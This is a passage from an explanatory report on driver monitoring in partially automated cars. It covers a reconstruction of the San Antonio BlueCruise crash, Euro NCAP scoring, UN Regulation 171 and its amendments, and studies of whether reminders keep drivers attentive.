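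The short distraction rule is the main difference from EU law, because it covers a driver who never looks away for long but keeps doing it. The rule must also define how long the driver has to look at the road before starting again from zero. NTSB, describing the October 2025 version of the protocol, put this at 2 seconds. The July 2026 version gives no figure and says the distraction ends when the driver has looked ahead long enough to "fully interpret the road situation". The newer wording is closer to what matters for safety, but a laboratory cannot time it. Euro NCAP also accepts other ways of detecting short distraction, so two cars with full marks may count short distractions differently.

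### San Antonio, second by second

On the evening of February 24, 2024, a man was driving his Ford Mach-E home to Houston on Interstate 10, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode, and following directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the center lane ahead of him. Its driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the Texas limit, although the NTSB could not establish why he had stopped. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was visible from 1,300 feet (396 meters), about 12 seconds away at the Ford's speed. Another driver ahead of the Ford had seen the Honda and changed lanes.

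The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph without braking and killed the Honda's driver. "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," the Ford driver told police. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. The monitoring system also rated him as attentive throughout the last five seconds before the crash, with medium to high confidence.

At 74.7 mph a car covers 33.4 meters every second. The table converts the driver's looks into distance, assuming a constant speed.

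| Where he looked | Duration | Distance covered | Distance to the Honda when the look began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center screen | 1.4 s | 47 m | 167 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 13 m | 120 m |
| Center screen | 1.6 s | 53 m | 107 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 13 m | 53 m |
| Center screen | 1.0 s | 33 m | 40 m |
| Road | 0.2 s | 7 m | 7 m |

In the last five seconds he looked at the screen for 4 seconds, while the car traveled 134 meters, and at the road for 1 second. Probably only his first look at the road came early enough to make much difference. If he had recognized the Honda when that look began, taken 1.5 seconds to react, and then braked hard at 7 meters per second squared, he would have hit it at about 26 mph unless he steered around it. When his second look began, he was 53 meters from the Honda and would have traveled 50 meters before he started to brake.

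The Ford alerted the driver after he looked away for 5 seconds without a break, and a single 0.2-second look ahead restarted the count. Ford told the NTSB that resetting the count takes a longer look after an alert for looking somewhere distant, such as the floor, but that did not apply here. His longest look at the screen lasted 1.6 seconds, so he got no alert in the last five seconds. Each of the three looks was also shorter than the 2-second maximum that NHTSA recommends to companies designing in-car screens.

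The system alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact. Each alert came after he had looked away from the road for 5 seconds, or for 8 if he was looking at the instruments, in which case the first alert is silent. He must therefore have begun the second look at least 13 seconds before the impact, so he was already looking away when the Honda came into view.

The EU rule did not apply in Texas, but its limits can be applied to the same record. Part of the Ford's center screen may lie within 10 degrees of the windshield, and looks at that part would not count at all. If the looks did count, the result depends on how short a look out of Area 3 must be to leave the count running. The carmaker sets that length, with a minimum of 0.05 seconds to allow for the eye's natural jumps. At that minimum, each of the driver's glances at the road would have restarted the count, and the car might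 not have warned him. At half a second, the count would have continued through the glances. If it had begun when the record did, it would have reached the 3.5-second limit 1.5 seconds before the crash, when the Honda was 50 meters away.

The EU limit would have done better on the earlier, unbroken look. Ford's alert came with 267 meters to go. The EU's 3.5-second limit would have triggered a warning by the time about 317 meters remained, and Euro NCAP's long distraction rule would have triggered one with between 301 and 334 meters to go.

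The extra 50 meters are worth having, but they probably did not decide the outcome. With the reaction time and braking assumed above, the Ford needed about 130 meters to stop, and the alert the driver got left him twice that. The alert did not escalate, so he must have looked up, at least briefly, before he went back to the screen.

**Euro NCAP's cumulative limit.** The NTSB concluded that the driver had been looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over Euro NCAP's limit of 10. It added two long looks away, of 5 to 8 seconds each, to the 4 seconds at the end, but most of the first look came before the last 30 seconds. An alert comes at the end of a look, so the look that triggered the first alert began at least 34 seconds before the impact, and only its last second counts. The recorded total is then 10 to 13 seconds, which only just reaches the limit, though there may have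 been other looks away that were not recorded.

Whether Euro NCAP's rule would have caught him depends on how he looked at the road between the alerts. The NTSB could not determine how far back the glancing went. A look ahead of 2 seconds would have cleared the count, and the record cannot exclude one. Taking the shortest looks that fit the alerts, there are three possibilities:

- He never looked ahead for 2 seconds after the first alert. The two long looks then add up to 10 seconds by the second alert, 267 meters from the Honda. A warning would have come no later than Ford's, and his brief glances afterward would not have cleared it.
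- He looked ahead for 2 seconds between the two long looks, but not after the second. The count would have been at least 9 seconds by the impact. It could have reached 10, but at the earliest 2.6 seconds before the impact, with 87 meters left.
- He looked ahead for 2 seconds right after the second alert. Only the final 4 seconds would have counted, and there would have been no warning.

The NTSB is right that the Ford's failure to add up short glances may have played a part, but the record does not prove that Euro NCAP's rule would have saved the Honda's driver. The rule is slow to act even on the pattern of glances at the end. A driver who looks away for 4 seconds in every 5 uses up the 10-second allowance in 12.5 seconds. At this speed the car covers 417 meters in that time, slightly more than the distance from which the Honda was visible.

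### What a brief glance proves

Every limit of this kind sets how long the driver may look away and what the driver must do to restart the count. The restart condition mattered more in the San Antonio crash, although the time limit gets more attention. Shortening Ford's limit from 5 seconds to 2 would have made no difference in the last five seconds before the crash, because the driver's longest look away was 1.6 seconds.

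Restarting the count makes sense if the driver has caught up with what is happening on the road by then. The NTSB cites experiments on how much people take in from short clips of road scenes. In a 2019 study by Wolfe and others, half of the clips contained a hazard, such as a vehicle cutting in. Younger people needed about a quarter of a second to detect it 80% of the time, and older people needed nearly half a second. In a 2022 study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, which is closer to conditions on a quiet highway at 9:48 p.m. People missed 57% of those hazards after a brief view.

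A stopped car is also harder to recognize than a sudden hazard. At a distance in the dark, it looks much like a moving one, and the main clue is that it appears to grow. During the first 0.4-second look ahead, the Honda's apparent size grew by about 12%. A driver watching steadily would have seen it keep growing, but this driver saw it in two glances 1.6 seconds apart and looked at a map between them.

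Looking away also impairs drivers after their eyes return to the road. Horrey and Wickens tested this in a driving simulator where hazards appeared only after drivers had looked up again. After glances inside the car of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in an average of 1.5 seconds and had no collisions. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and collided more often. A count that resets to zero as soon as the eyes return does not include this lingering effect.

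If any brief glance resets the timer, the system measures whether the driver is complying with the rule, but gives little indication of whether the driver knows what is on the road. Under Ford's limit, a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, look up for 0.2, and repeat this indefinitely without an alert. That driver would be looking away 96% of the time, and at 74.7 mph would see the road for 7 meters in every 170. A driver can fall into this pattern without planning to, by learning how brief a glance will stop the chime, much as the Williston driver apparently did with the wheel.

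Requiring a longer look ahead helps, but drivers can also meet that requirement without being aware of the road. A driver could look away three times for 2.9 seconds each, with quick glances at the road in between, then look ahead for 2 seconds and start again. On a strict reading, this stays within both of Euro NCAP's distraction limits, even though the driver is looking away 78% of the time.

The argument for an easy reset is that a strict one penalizes good drivers. Someone who checks the mirror, the speedometer and the mirror again before changing lanes looks away several times in quick succession, and a chime at that moment would itself be a distraction. Euro NCAP partly avoids this problem by treating mirrors and instruments separately.

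Euro NCAP also uses a stricter count for making forward collision warning or emergency braking react sooner, where a false alarm does not burden the driver. This count starts within a second of any look away and ends only after the driver has looked ahead for at least one unbroken second. Based on the San Antonio record, it would have started during the driver's first look at the screen and still been running at the impact, because none of his looks at the road lasted longer than 0.4 seconds.

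## What the car must do, and how much help it may give

Once a monitoring system has counted a lapse in attention, the car must respond. Euro NCAP's protocols reward four responses, which differ mainly in how much they rely on the inattentive driver.

| Response | What the car does | What it needs from the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Shows a visual warning with a sound or vibration | To notice it and look up |
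| Compensate | Gives collision warnings or brakes earlier than for an attentive driver | A reaction to the warning, or nothing if the car brakes |
| Withdraw | Switches off the steering and speed assistance | To drive by hand |
| Stop | Slows to a halt, if possible out of the traffic | Nothing |

### Warnings and earlier braking

To earn Euro NCAP's points for warnings, a car must warn a distracted driver immediately when travelling at 20 km/h (12 mph) or faster. The warnings for sleep and microsleep must be distinct from the others and feel more urgent. For a drowsy driver, the car may suggest rest areas on the navigation screen instead.

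Repeated chimes annoy people, so the protocol makes a large concession. If a car also compensates for distraction, its maker may let the driver acknowledge the first distraction warning and get no more until the next journey. The compensation must continue, and the driver may not turn it down.

To earn points for compensating, a car must give its forward collision warning or start its emergency braking at least 200 milliseconds earlier for a distracted or impaired driver than for an attentive one. It must do this at least when it approaches a stopped car, a stopped motorcycle or a slower car. At 74.7 mph, the speed of the San Antonio crash, a car covers 6.7 meters in 200 milliseconds. If it brakes at 7 meters per second squared but starts 200 milliseconds too late to stop in time, it hits the obstacle at about 22 mph.

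An earlier warning helps less than earlier braking, because the driver still has to react. In the simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, long glances inside the car delayed drivers' responses by half a second. The 200-millisecond minimum offsets less than half of that delay. Compensation also works only for hazards the car can detect, and Ford did not expect emergency braking to recognize a stationary vehicle at highway speed in the dark.

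When the camera shows that the driver is watching the road, the car may hold back its lane corrections or drop them altogether. This gives drivers a reason to accept a camera aimed at their face.

### Withdrawing the assistance

Lock-out means withdrawing the assistance for the rest of a journey, or for a set time, after repeated lapses. Euro NCAP's *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), which grades partial automation separately from the star rating, gives 4 bonus points to a car that locks the driver out for the rest of the journey after three distractions within 30 minutes. Long looks away, short ones that add up, and phone use all count as distractions. The car must withdraw the assistance in a way the driver can handle, because the driver has just been distracted.

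The bonus is a weaker incentive because Euro NCAP caps the distraction section, which includes it, at 20 points. A car that only warns can earn 15 of them, and lock-out raises that to 19. A car that also adjusts its assistance when the driver is distracted can reach all 20 without ever withdrawing the assistance, so adding lock-out earns it nothing more.

Lock-out avoids the main weakness of fines and crashes as deterrents because it comes within minutes, every time. Drivers therefore don't learn from uneventful trips that the risk is imaginary. Lock-out should be most useful against deliberate misuse, such as playing a phone game, but it can do little about mind-wandering.

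The obvious objection to lock-out is that it hands all the driving to someone who has just shown that they are not paying attention. This is tolerable for a distracted driver, because steering by hand gives them a reason to look up, but it could be the worst available response to a drowsy one. Euro NCAP ties lock-out to visual distraction only. If a driver falls asleep while steering by hand, its engagement protocol accepts switching the assistance on, presumably because a car that holds its lane is safer than one that nobody is steering.

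### Stopping the car

If a driver ignores a distraction warning for 3 seconds or keeps their eyes closed for 6, they count as unresponsive, and the car must start what Euro NCAP calls an emergency function. The car keeps its lane and its distance from the traffic ahead while it slows to a stop, or at least to below 10 km/h (6 mph). The function must begin no later than 5 seconds after the car starts a distinct warning, and the car gives up control if the driver responds.

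The grading protocol for partial automation also awards points for where the car stops. Slowing to a halt in the same lane earns 10 points. Moving one lane toward the slowest lane adds 3, moving up to two lanes to reach it adds 4, and reaching the emergency lane or a breakdown bay adds 5. The extra points make sense because a car stopped in the middle of a highway is the kind of stationary vehicle that the two Fords hit.

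To check a car that detects an unresponsive driver from the lack of steering, the laboratory drives it at 80 km/h (50 mph) on an empty track with the assistance on. The test driver says "hands off" and lets go of the wheel. The car may come to a stop, or its assistance may switch off. In the worst case, it drives on until the test driver has to brake at the end of the track.

### The legal minimum in UN Regulation 171

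Euro NCAP's points are an incentive, but in countries that apply it, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) is a condition of type approval for "driver control assistance systems", its term for Level 2. The regulation entered into force on 22 September 2024. According to its introduction, drivers trust a better system more and supervise it less over time. Carmakers must therefore guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the car must monitor both the driver's hands and gaze.

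The regulation sets the latest moment for each step. A hands-on request tells the driver to hold the wheel, and an eyes-on request tells the driver to look at the road. A direct control alert tells the driver to immediately take over the steering, or both the steering and the speed. The table gives the times for a driver who never responds, at speeds above 10 km/h.

| Step | Driver looks away | Driver lets go of the wheel |
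|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s, or 10 s if the car confirms that the driver is watching |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 15 s, or 20 s |
| Direct control alert | 13 s | No separate limit |
| Car begins a safe stop | 18 s | 25 s, or 30 s |

At 130 km/h (81 mph), a car travels 181 meters before it must issue the first eyes-on request and 650 meters before it must begin to stop.

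This is much stricter than what came before. Under the older rules, as Mütze described them, a car checked only whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. If they were not, it showed a warning after 15 seconds, sounded one after 30, and switched off the steering assistance after a minute, by which time it could have traveled 2 kilometers. Under Regulation 171, the car stops instead of withdrawing assistance from a driver who is still not responding.

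Mütze still thought the 5-second limit for looking away was too long, and urged governments to set it at 3.5 seconds, or preferably 2. He cited a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances of more than 2 seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. He also objected to the drafters of Regulation 171 taking the EU's extended limit for difficult conditions and applying it to all conditions. As the campaigners wanted, Regulation 171 counts a look at the dashboard as looking away, which closes a gap in the EU rule.

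The regulation is vaguer about repeated glances. A driver counts as attentive again after looking at the road for "a sufficient duration", which must be at least 200 milliseconds. The San Antonio driver's last look at the road lasted that long. Carmakers must also have a strategy for several short looks away in a row, such as requiring a longer look at the road before the count restarts. They choose the strategy themselves, so how strict it is depends largely on how hard the approval authority presses them.

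Its lock-out rule is weak. Carmakers need only disable the assistance after prolonged inattention has led to more than one safe stop, and only until the driver next starts the car. So a driver could ignore the car for 18 seconds, let it begin to stop, take over, and switch the assistance back on. Euro NCAP's bonus requires a lock-out after three distractions, long before any emergency.

Regulation 171 also limits the assistance. The car may not start a lane change while it is warning the driver about inattention, and drivers may not set the system to routinely exceed the speed limit by a chosen amount, an option Ford offers.

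### Wider hands-free use

The original Regulation 171 required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. *UN working party cautious on driving features that blur the lines* (2025), from Mütze's organization, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), reports that the UN's working party on automated vehicles agreed in January 2025 to allow hands-free driving on motorways. The working party also agreed to let the car start a lane change there by itself, as long as the driver was holding the wheel. These amendments became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025).

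A second set of amendments goes further. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the car will be able to overtake on its own initiative, and the driver will no longer have to confirm the maneuver. The driver's hands may be off the wheel on motorways but must be on it on all other roads, including city streets. The main safeguard is a check that the driver is looking ahead. The amendments also tighten driver monitoring and require carmakers to report safety-critical events to the authorities, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026).

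These amendments are not in force as of early December 2026. The UN's vehicle forum adopted them in June (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). Countries have six months from the official notification to object, a period that ran from 26 March to 26 September 2025 for the previous set. Because the new amendments were adopted in late June, they cannot take effect before late December, and January 2027 is more likely.

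Norway's representative entered a reservation when the working party approved the draft in January 2026. Norway welcomed the better monitoring, but thought that extending hands-free driving and maneuvers started by the car might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions had been safe enough, and whether anyone had evaluated them before amending them again. Norway raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each set of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety defects in the previous one. This did not address what China and Norway had asked, since they had not claimed that the earlier versions were defective but wanted to know how they had performed before building on them. The chair of the working party said that the group would welcome safety data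 from all delegations.

In line with the research on supervision, ETSC argues that drivers become less attentive as systems become more capable, and objects that the rules leave them fully responsible for whatever the car does. A driver who faces the road may still not be thinking about it. Mütze, in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, called for a ban on both features in Level 2 cars until scientists agree that they are safe. ETSC also complains that the EU has no central body to collect reports of crashes with these systems, as NHTSA does in the United States, so it would be hard to tell in Europe whether the critics were right.

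Giving up the hands-on check may do less harm than ETSC fears, since the Mountain View driver's hands on the wheel were a poor guide to his attention. No longer asking the driver to confirm maneuvers may matter more. Having to approve a lane change briefly interrupts the driver and gives him a reason to check the mirrors, and interruptions were one of the few things that restored people's performance in Mackworth's clock test. That prompt disappears when the car overtakes by itself. Regulation 171 partly replaces it by requiring the car to tell the driver about such a maneuver beforehand, by at least 3 seconds where possible.

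A further proposal would widen hands-free use by allowing it at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. In the suggested definition given in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171*, these roads have at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical barrier between directions and no junctions or marked crossings at road level, but cyclists and pedestrians may use them. In May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), Norway asked what the safety benefit would be, and China objected that the concept did not fit its road classification. The working party amended the proposal and sent it to a vote in November 2026.

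The Netherlands has already gone beyond the UN rules. On 10 April 2026 its vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), using an EU exemption for technology that does not fit the harmonized rules. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* describes a system that allows hands-off driving and starts maneuvers itself, in cities and on rural roads. The system tracks the driver's eyes and judges whether the driver's hands are "available" to take the wheel. If the driver stays inattentive, it gives warnings and then temporarily locks the driver out. EU-wide approval requires a vote by the member states, but each country can recognize the Dutch decision on its own. The United Kingdom and Japan have called for a pause in the UN work until there is more experience with what the rules already allow.

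China is writing its own national standard for Level 2 systems, and its representative told the UN working party that it was following Regulation 171 closely. Its question about evidence and its objection to highway-like roads suggest that it will not automatically copy each new set of amendments. China is also preparing mandatory standards for Levels 3 and 4. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that these will strengthen the requirements for training and informing users, to prevent misuse. The standards would then rely partly on instruction, which has worked poorly for drivers at Level 2.

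### The balance principle

Regulation 171 sets a minimum for supervision that does not rise with the quality of the assistance, while Euro NCAP's balance principle links the two. Its grading protocol scores a partial automation system out of 100 on vehicle assistance (how well it steers and controls speed) and out of 100 on driver engagement. Euro NCAP takes the lower of these scores and adds a safety backup score, also out of 100, for how the car handles blocked sensors, unresponsive drivers and imminent collisions. A system needs 100 points for an Entry grade, 120 for Moderate, 140 for Good and 160 for Very Good.

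| Assistance | Engagement | Safety backup | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 70 | 60 + 70 = 130 | Moderate |
| 100 | 60 | 70 | 60 + 70 = 130 | Moderate |
| 90 | 80 | 70 | 80 + 70 = 150 | Good |
| 90 | 90 | 70 | 90 + 70 = 160 | Very Good |

The car in the top row gains nothing from perfect assistance. Its maker can improve the grade only through driver engagement or the safety backup, and once engagement reaches 90, assistance becomes the limit again. This gives the maker a reason to spend more on driver engagement when better assistance would otherwise make the driver's lapses more likely. Makers can still sell the car in the second row, but it gets no credit for the extra help.

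The principle is only as good as the engagement score, and only a quarter of that score comes from driver monitoring.

| Part of the engagement score | Points |
|---|---|
| Consumer information: name, marketing, quick start guide, handbook | 25 |
| Display of what the system is doing | 25 |
| Driver monitoring | 25 |
| Driving collaboration: how the car reacts when the driver steers | 25 |

A car with no driver monitoring could score 75 for engagement, which would let it earn up to 75 points for assistance. With all 75 of those points and 70 for safety backup, it would total 145 and get a Good grade. Euro NCAP discourages this with a rule in its star rating, which most buyers are more likely to see. A car loses all 25 driver monitoring points in that rating if its assistance system scores below half marks for driver monitoring or driving collaboration.

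The system's name also affects the grade. A name that includes "assist" gets 10 points, a neutral name gets 5, and a name that includes "auto" or "pilot", or otherwise suggests more automation than the car provides, gets none. If the car in the top row has a name that gets no points, renaming it can raise its engagement score to 70 and its total to 140, a Good grade. Names probably affect what drivers expect, as the Culver City driver's complaint about "Autopilot" suggests. But a new name seems unlikely to make a car as much safer as a 10-point improvement in its monitoring would.

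### Conditions on the assistance

Other parts of the protocol limit when the assistance may run. A car gets points for detecting distraction only if the assistance cannot start while the driver camera is blocked or broken. If the camera fails during a drive, the assistance must switch off within 10 seconds and stay off until the camera works again. If the driver has turned off the monitoring, switching on the assistance must turn it back on. These conditions prevent drivers from covering the lens to use the assistance unmonitored. Regulation 171 also requires working monitoring before the assistance starts. But if the car then temporarily loses track of the driver's gaze, the regulation specifically bars it only from leaving its lane.

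A carmaker earns 5 points for its marketing, but loses them if it calls the system self-driving or shows a driver with no hands on the wheel. Regulation 171 also prohibits carmakers from misleading customers about the system's capabilities, limits or level of automation.

One of the largest items in the engagement score gives 20 points to a car that lets the driver steer without cancelling the assistance. In the test, the car travels at 72 km/h (45 mph) and the laboratory steers it close to the edge of its lane, as a driver would to miss a pothole. The lane centering must keep helping throughout. If the driver moves partly into the next lane and returns, or changes lanes completely, it may pause, but it must resume by itself. Another 5 points depend on how much force the driver needs to steer. The car gets all 5 if steering takes at most a third more force with the assistance on, or if the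 force needed is very small, and none if the force more than doubles.

This is engagement by design, meaning that ordinary use of the car keeps the driver involved, without the car having to detect a lapse in attention. A system that resists the driver's steering, or shuts down at every touch, discourages people from touching the wheel. One that shares the steering lets them correct the car whenever they like, which also keeps some of their skill in use, as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. In hands-free driving, the driver can still steer, but nothing in the design gives them a reason to.

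### Loosening the rules as the car improves

The balance principle assumes that a more capable system needs more engagement from its driver. A carmaker can argue the opposite, that a system that makes fewer mistakes needs less watching and should interrupt less. Euro NCAP's own protocol partly reflects this view. With the assistance on, a car may wait 50% longer before giving its long distraction warning, for example 4.5 seconds instead of 3. The delay must depend on conditions, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, and in at least one demanding setting the warning must come as early as it does in manual driving. On a quiet highway, though, a driver may look away for longer before the warning with the automation on than without it.

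The argument for relaxing the limits has some merit, since a car that fails less often can be safer even if its driver pays less attention. But the carmaker has to know how often the system fails and what share of those failures drivers miss. That share is hard to measure because the failures are so rare. It also changes with the limits, since drivers who get fewer warnings have less reason to look up.

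Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* reported in September 2026 that Tesla says both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel. Many owners say the systems let them take their hands off for long periods. The Dutch approval, which requires only that hands be available, is closer to what these owners describe than to what Tesla says.

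The same article covers a letter from Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi to the US transportation secretary. The letter cited 43 videos, found by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them from 2026. Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested the safeguards with a blocked camera, or with drivers who use sunglasses or hats to defeat the camera. The videos are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because some may have been staged and people rarely film drivers who stay awake. But if even a few are genuine, they show cars that kept driving while the driver slept, three years after Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles to make sure that drivers paid attention. Under Euro NCAP's emergency function, a car would have to begin stopping within about 11 seconds of the driver's eyes closing.

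### Removing the supervisor

The remaining option is to build a car that does not need a supervisor. In Google's early highway tests, employees were supposed to watch the road while its cars drove, but some soon stopped. Google concluded that a system good enough to be useful would also lead its driver to stop paying attention, so its project, which became Waymo, turned to cars without a human driver.

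The UN forum adopted international rules for such cars on 24 June 2026, at the same session as the hands-free amendments. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), the new rules take effect in January 2027 and require manufacturers to test their systems rigorously, submit their safety management to audits, monitor cars in use and record data. The manufacturer must show that the car poses no unreasonable risk, so the rules make the company responsible for much of the work that Level 2 leaves to the driver.

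The FIA, the international federation of motoring organizations, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving. It also warns that people can mistake hands-free assistance, during which the driver remains responsible, for self-driving. The new hands-free rules make that mistake easier. From the driver's seat, a Level 2 car that overtakes by itself on a motorway looks much like a car that needs no supervision, but the driver is responsible for everything the Level 2 car does and for little of what the other car does.

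A company can remove the supervisor only once the machine can handle its own failures. It has to test the machine to find out whether it can, and meanwhile someone still has to watch the road, as Rafaela Vasquez was supposed to do in Tempe.

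## Whether driver monitoring works

Driver monitoring might change where drivers look and what they do with their hands, keep them ready to act when the automation fails, or reduce crashes. Each effect needs its own evidence, because a driver can obey every reminder and still hit a stopped car. There is good evidence that reminders change behavior, although it is stronger for hands than for eyes. There is little evidence that reminders keep drivers ready to act, and the crash studies so far cannot show whether better monitoring saves lives.

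### How drivers adapt to reminders

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people new to partial automation while each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot checked only for torque on the steering wheel. It first gave a silent reminder, with an icon, a flashing blue light and a message on the central screen telling the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did not respond, usually within 15 seconds, the car added sounds, then slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

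| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that stayed silent, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Share of cases in which the driver had a hand on the wheel when the reminder began | 80% | 43% |
| Lock-outs | 9 | 1 |

The drivers learned the timing of the reminders, triggering more of them but letting fewer escalate. In week 1, most reminders went to people who had a hand on the wheel but were not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. By week 4, most went to people who had let go. Multiplying the figures in the table gives about 52 silent reminders with no hands on the wheel per 1,000 miles in week 1 and about 189 in week 4. These figures are approximate because the researchers could not always see the driver's hands on video.

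When reminded, drivers who had let go of the wheel took about 2.6 seconds to put a hand back on it, and this hardly changed over the month. But by week 4 they let go again about a second sooner after the reminder ended. Around the silent reminders, they also spent 9 percentage points more of their time on activities unrelated to driving than in week 1.

The reminders did not make drivers look at the road more. Drivers looked at the road, windows or mirrors 77% of the time in the 10 seconds before a silent reminder, 56% while it was showing and 74% in the 10 seconds afterward. Many were reading the reminder, since the share of time spent looking at the screen rose from 12% to 32% while it was showing. A camera-based system with a sound or vibration might do better, but this study can't show that.

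The sample was small, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 lock-outs. The researchers also had no group that drove without reminders. Drivers might have taken their hands off the wheel at least as often if Autopilot had never reminded them.

For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent 29 people a Volvo S90 for four weeks each. The car had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers sorted the drivers into three groups. The first update kept the automated steering on in more places, and the second added reminders that changed color and became louder or more insistent. The table shows the share of highway time that drivers spent on distracting activities such as eating, grooming or using a phone.

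| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either update (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| After the steering update (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| After both updates (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

The drivers with the strongest reminders were the most distracted. Yet with Pilot Assist on, they had both hands off the wheel no more than 2% of the time. They mostly met the torque sensor's requirement while doing something else.

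This does not show that the stronger reminders made drivers worse. For the last group, the researchers recruited people who drove more on highways, and the training stressed the benefits of the automation. The first two groups also used Pilot Assist very little. The 24.7% figure comes from about 36 minutes of driving by ten people in total. Nearly all of the 24.7% was eating, grooming and handling objects, so one long meal could account for much of it. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), Reagan concluded only that the technology was associated with more distraction in all three groups.

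### Whether drivers are ready to act

In both BlueCruise crashes, Ford's camera alerts made the driver look back at the road briefly. Neither driver braked before hitting a stopped car, 26 seconds after the alert in Philadelphia and 8 seconds after it in San Antonio. The crashes show that a driver can look up after an alert and still not respond to a hazard. Two crashes cannot show how often alerts succeed, because nobody investigates drives on which an alert made someone look up in time.

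Mueller and colleagues measured how quickly drivers responded to an icon asking for a hand on the wheel. A driver who has learned to answer the icon quickly has not necessarily become quicker at recognizing a stopped truck. To test readiness, researchers would have to put an unexpected hazard in front of drivers under different kinds of monitoring and compare their reactions.

NHTSA has done little of this testing. LexBlog's account of the agency's November 2025 public research meeting lists one driver monitoring project, a risk assessment. NHTSA was reviewing existing studies, cataloguing the monitoring in current Level 2 and Level 3 cars, and identifying the main risks. It had not yet drafted a report. The project may help NHTSA write a standard, but it does not measure whether monitored drivers react better.

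NHTSA's *Driver Monitoring System (DMS) in SAE L2 Driver Support Systems* (2025) proposes experiments with up to 264 people using Level 2 cars with driver monitoring. The agency published the proposal in August 2025 and received one comment. The experiments had not begun by April 2026, when NHTSA was still seeking approval from the White House budget office, which has to clear federal surveys and experiments of this kind.

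According to the National Law Review, NHTSA also plans to have 48 people complete four drives with "contextual" monitoring. Like current systems, this tracks the driver's gaze and head, but it also uses heart rate, the handling of the car and whether the driver has looked toward hazards. That last measure reflects readiness more closely than time spent facing forward, because it relates gaze to what is on the road.

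Some evidence suggests that the design of the assistance also affects drivers' readiness. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners of Ford, General Motors, Nissan, Infiniti and Tesla cars. Owners whose systems stayed on when they steered were 40% to 48% less likely to say that they would stay hands-free in situations that would make most people nervous. Survey answers are weak evidence of how people actually drive, and owners of different makes differ in other ways. But the result is consistent with Euro NCAP's reasoning for awarding points for shared steering.

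### What the IIHS ratings measure

IIHS began rating the safeguards on partial automation in March 2024. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports that of the first 14 systems, none was rated good, one was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024), the acceptable system was Teammate on the Lexus LS, and the marginal ones were General Motors' Super Cruise and one version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The poor ones included Ford's BlueCruise, Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and a Genesis system.

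To get a good rating, a system must monitor both gaze and hands, escalate through several kinds of alert, and involve the driver in automatic lane changes. These criteria are sensible and based on research about how people respond to alerts. But IIHS rates equipment, so the ratings can't show whether drivers of the Lexus crash less often than drivers of the others. That would be worth testing once enough cars with good and poor ratings have been on the road for a few years. The ratings do show that weak monitoring was the norm in 2024, so the crashes and studies from that period mostly involve systems that IIHS considers inadequate.

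### Crashes and insurance claims

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, compares insurance claims for cars with and without particular features. Hagerty's *Research Offers Little Evidence That Partial Automation Prevents Crashes* reports its results for claims over damage to other people's property. Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 that had emergency braking and collision warnings produced 8% fewer claims than Rogues without them. For BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017, emergency braking accounted for a 13% reduction. Partial automation added no statistically significant benefit in either case.

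IIHS points out that claims data do not record whether the automation was on or what kind of road the car was on, so the many claims for parking-lot dents could hide a benefit on highways. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore used police reports for the same models. She compared rear-end and lane-departure crashes on highways, and used roads with limits of 35 mph or less as a check, since drivers have much less use for partial automation there. This is the 2024 comparison in which the cars with partial automation did not crash less often.

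These studies compare cars with and without partial automation, so they do not test monitoring. Automation may prevent some crashes while inattention causes others, in which case better monitoring could produce a net benefit where the studies found none. It may also be that both effects are small.

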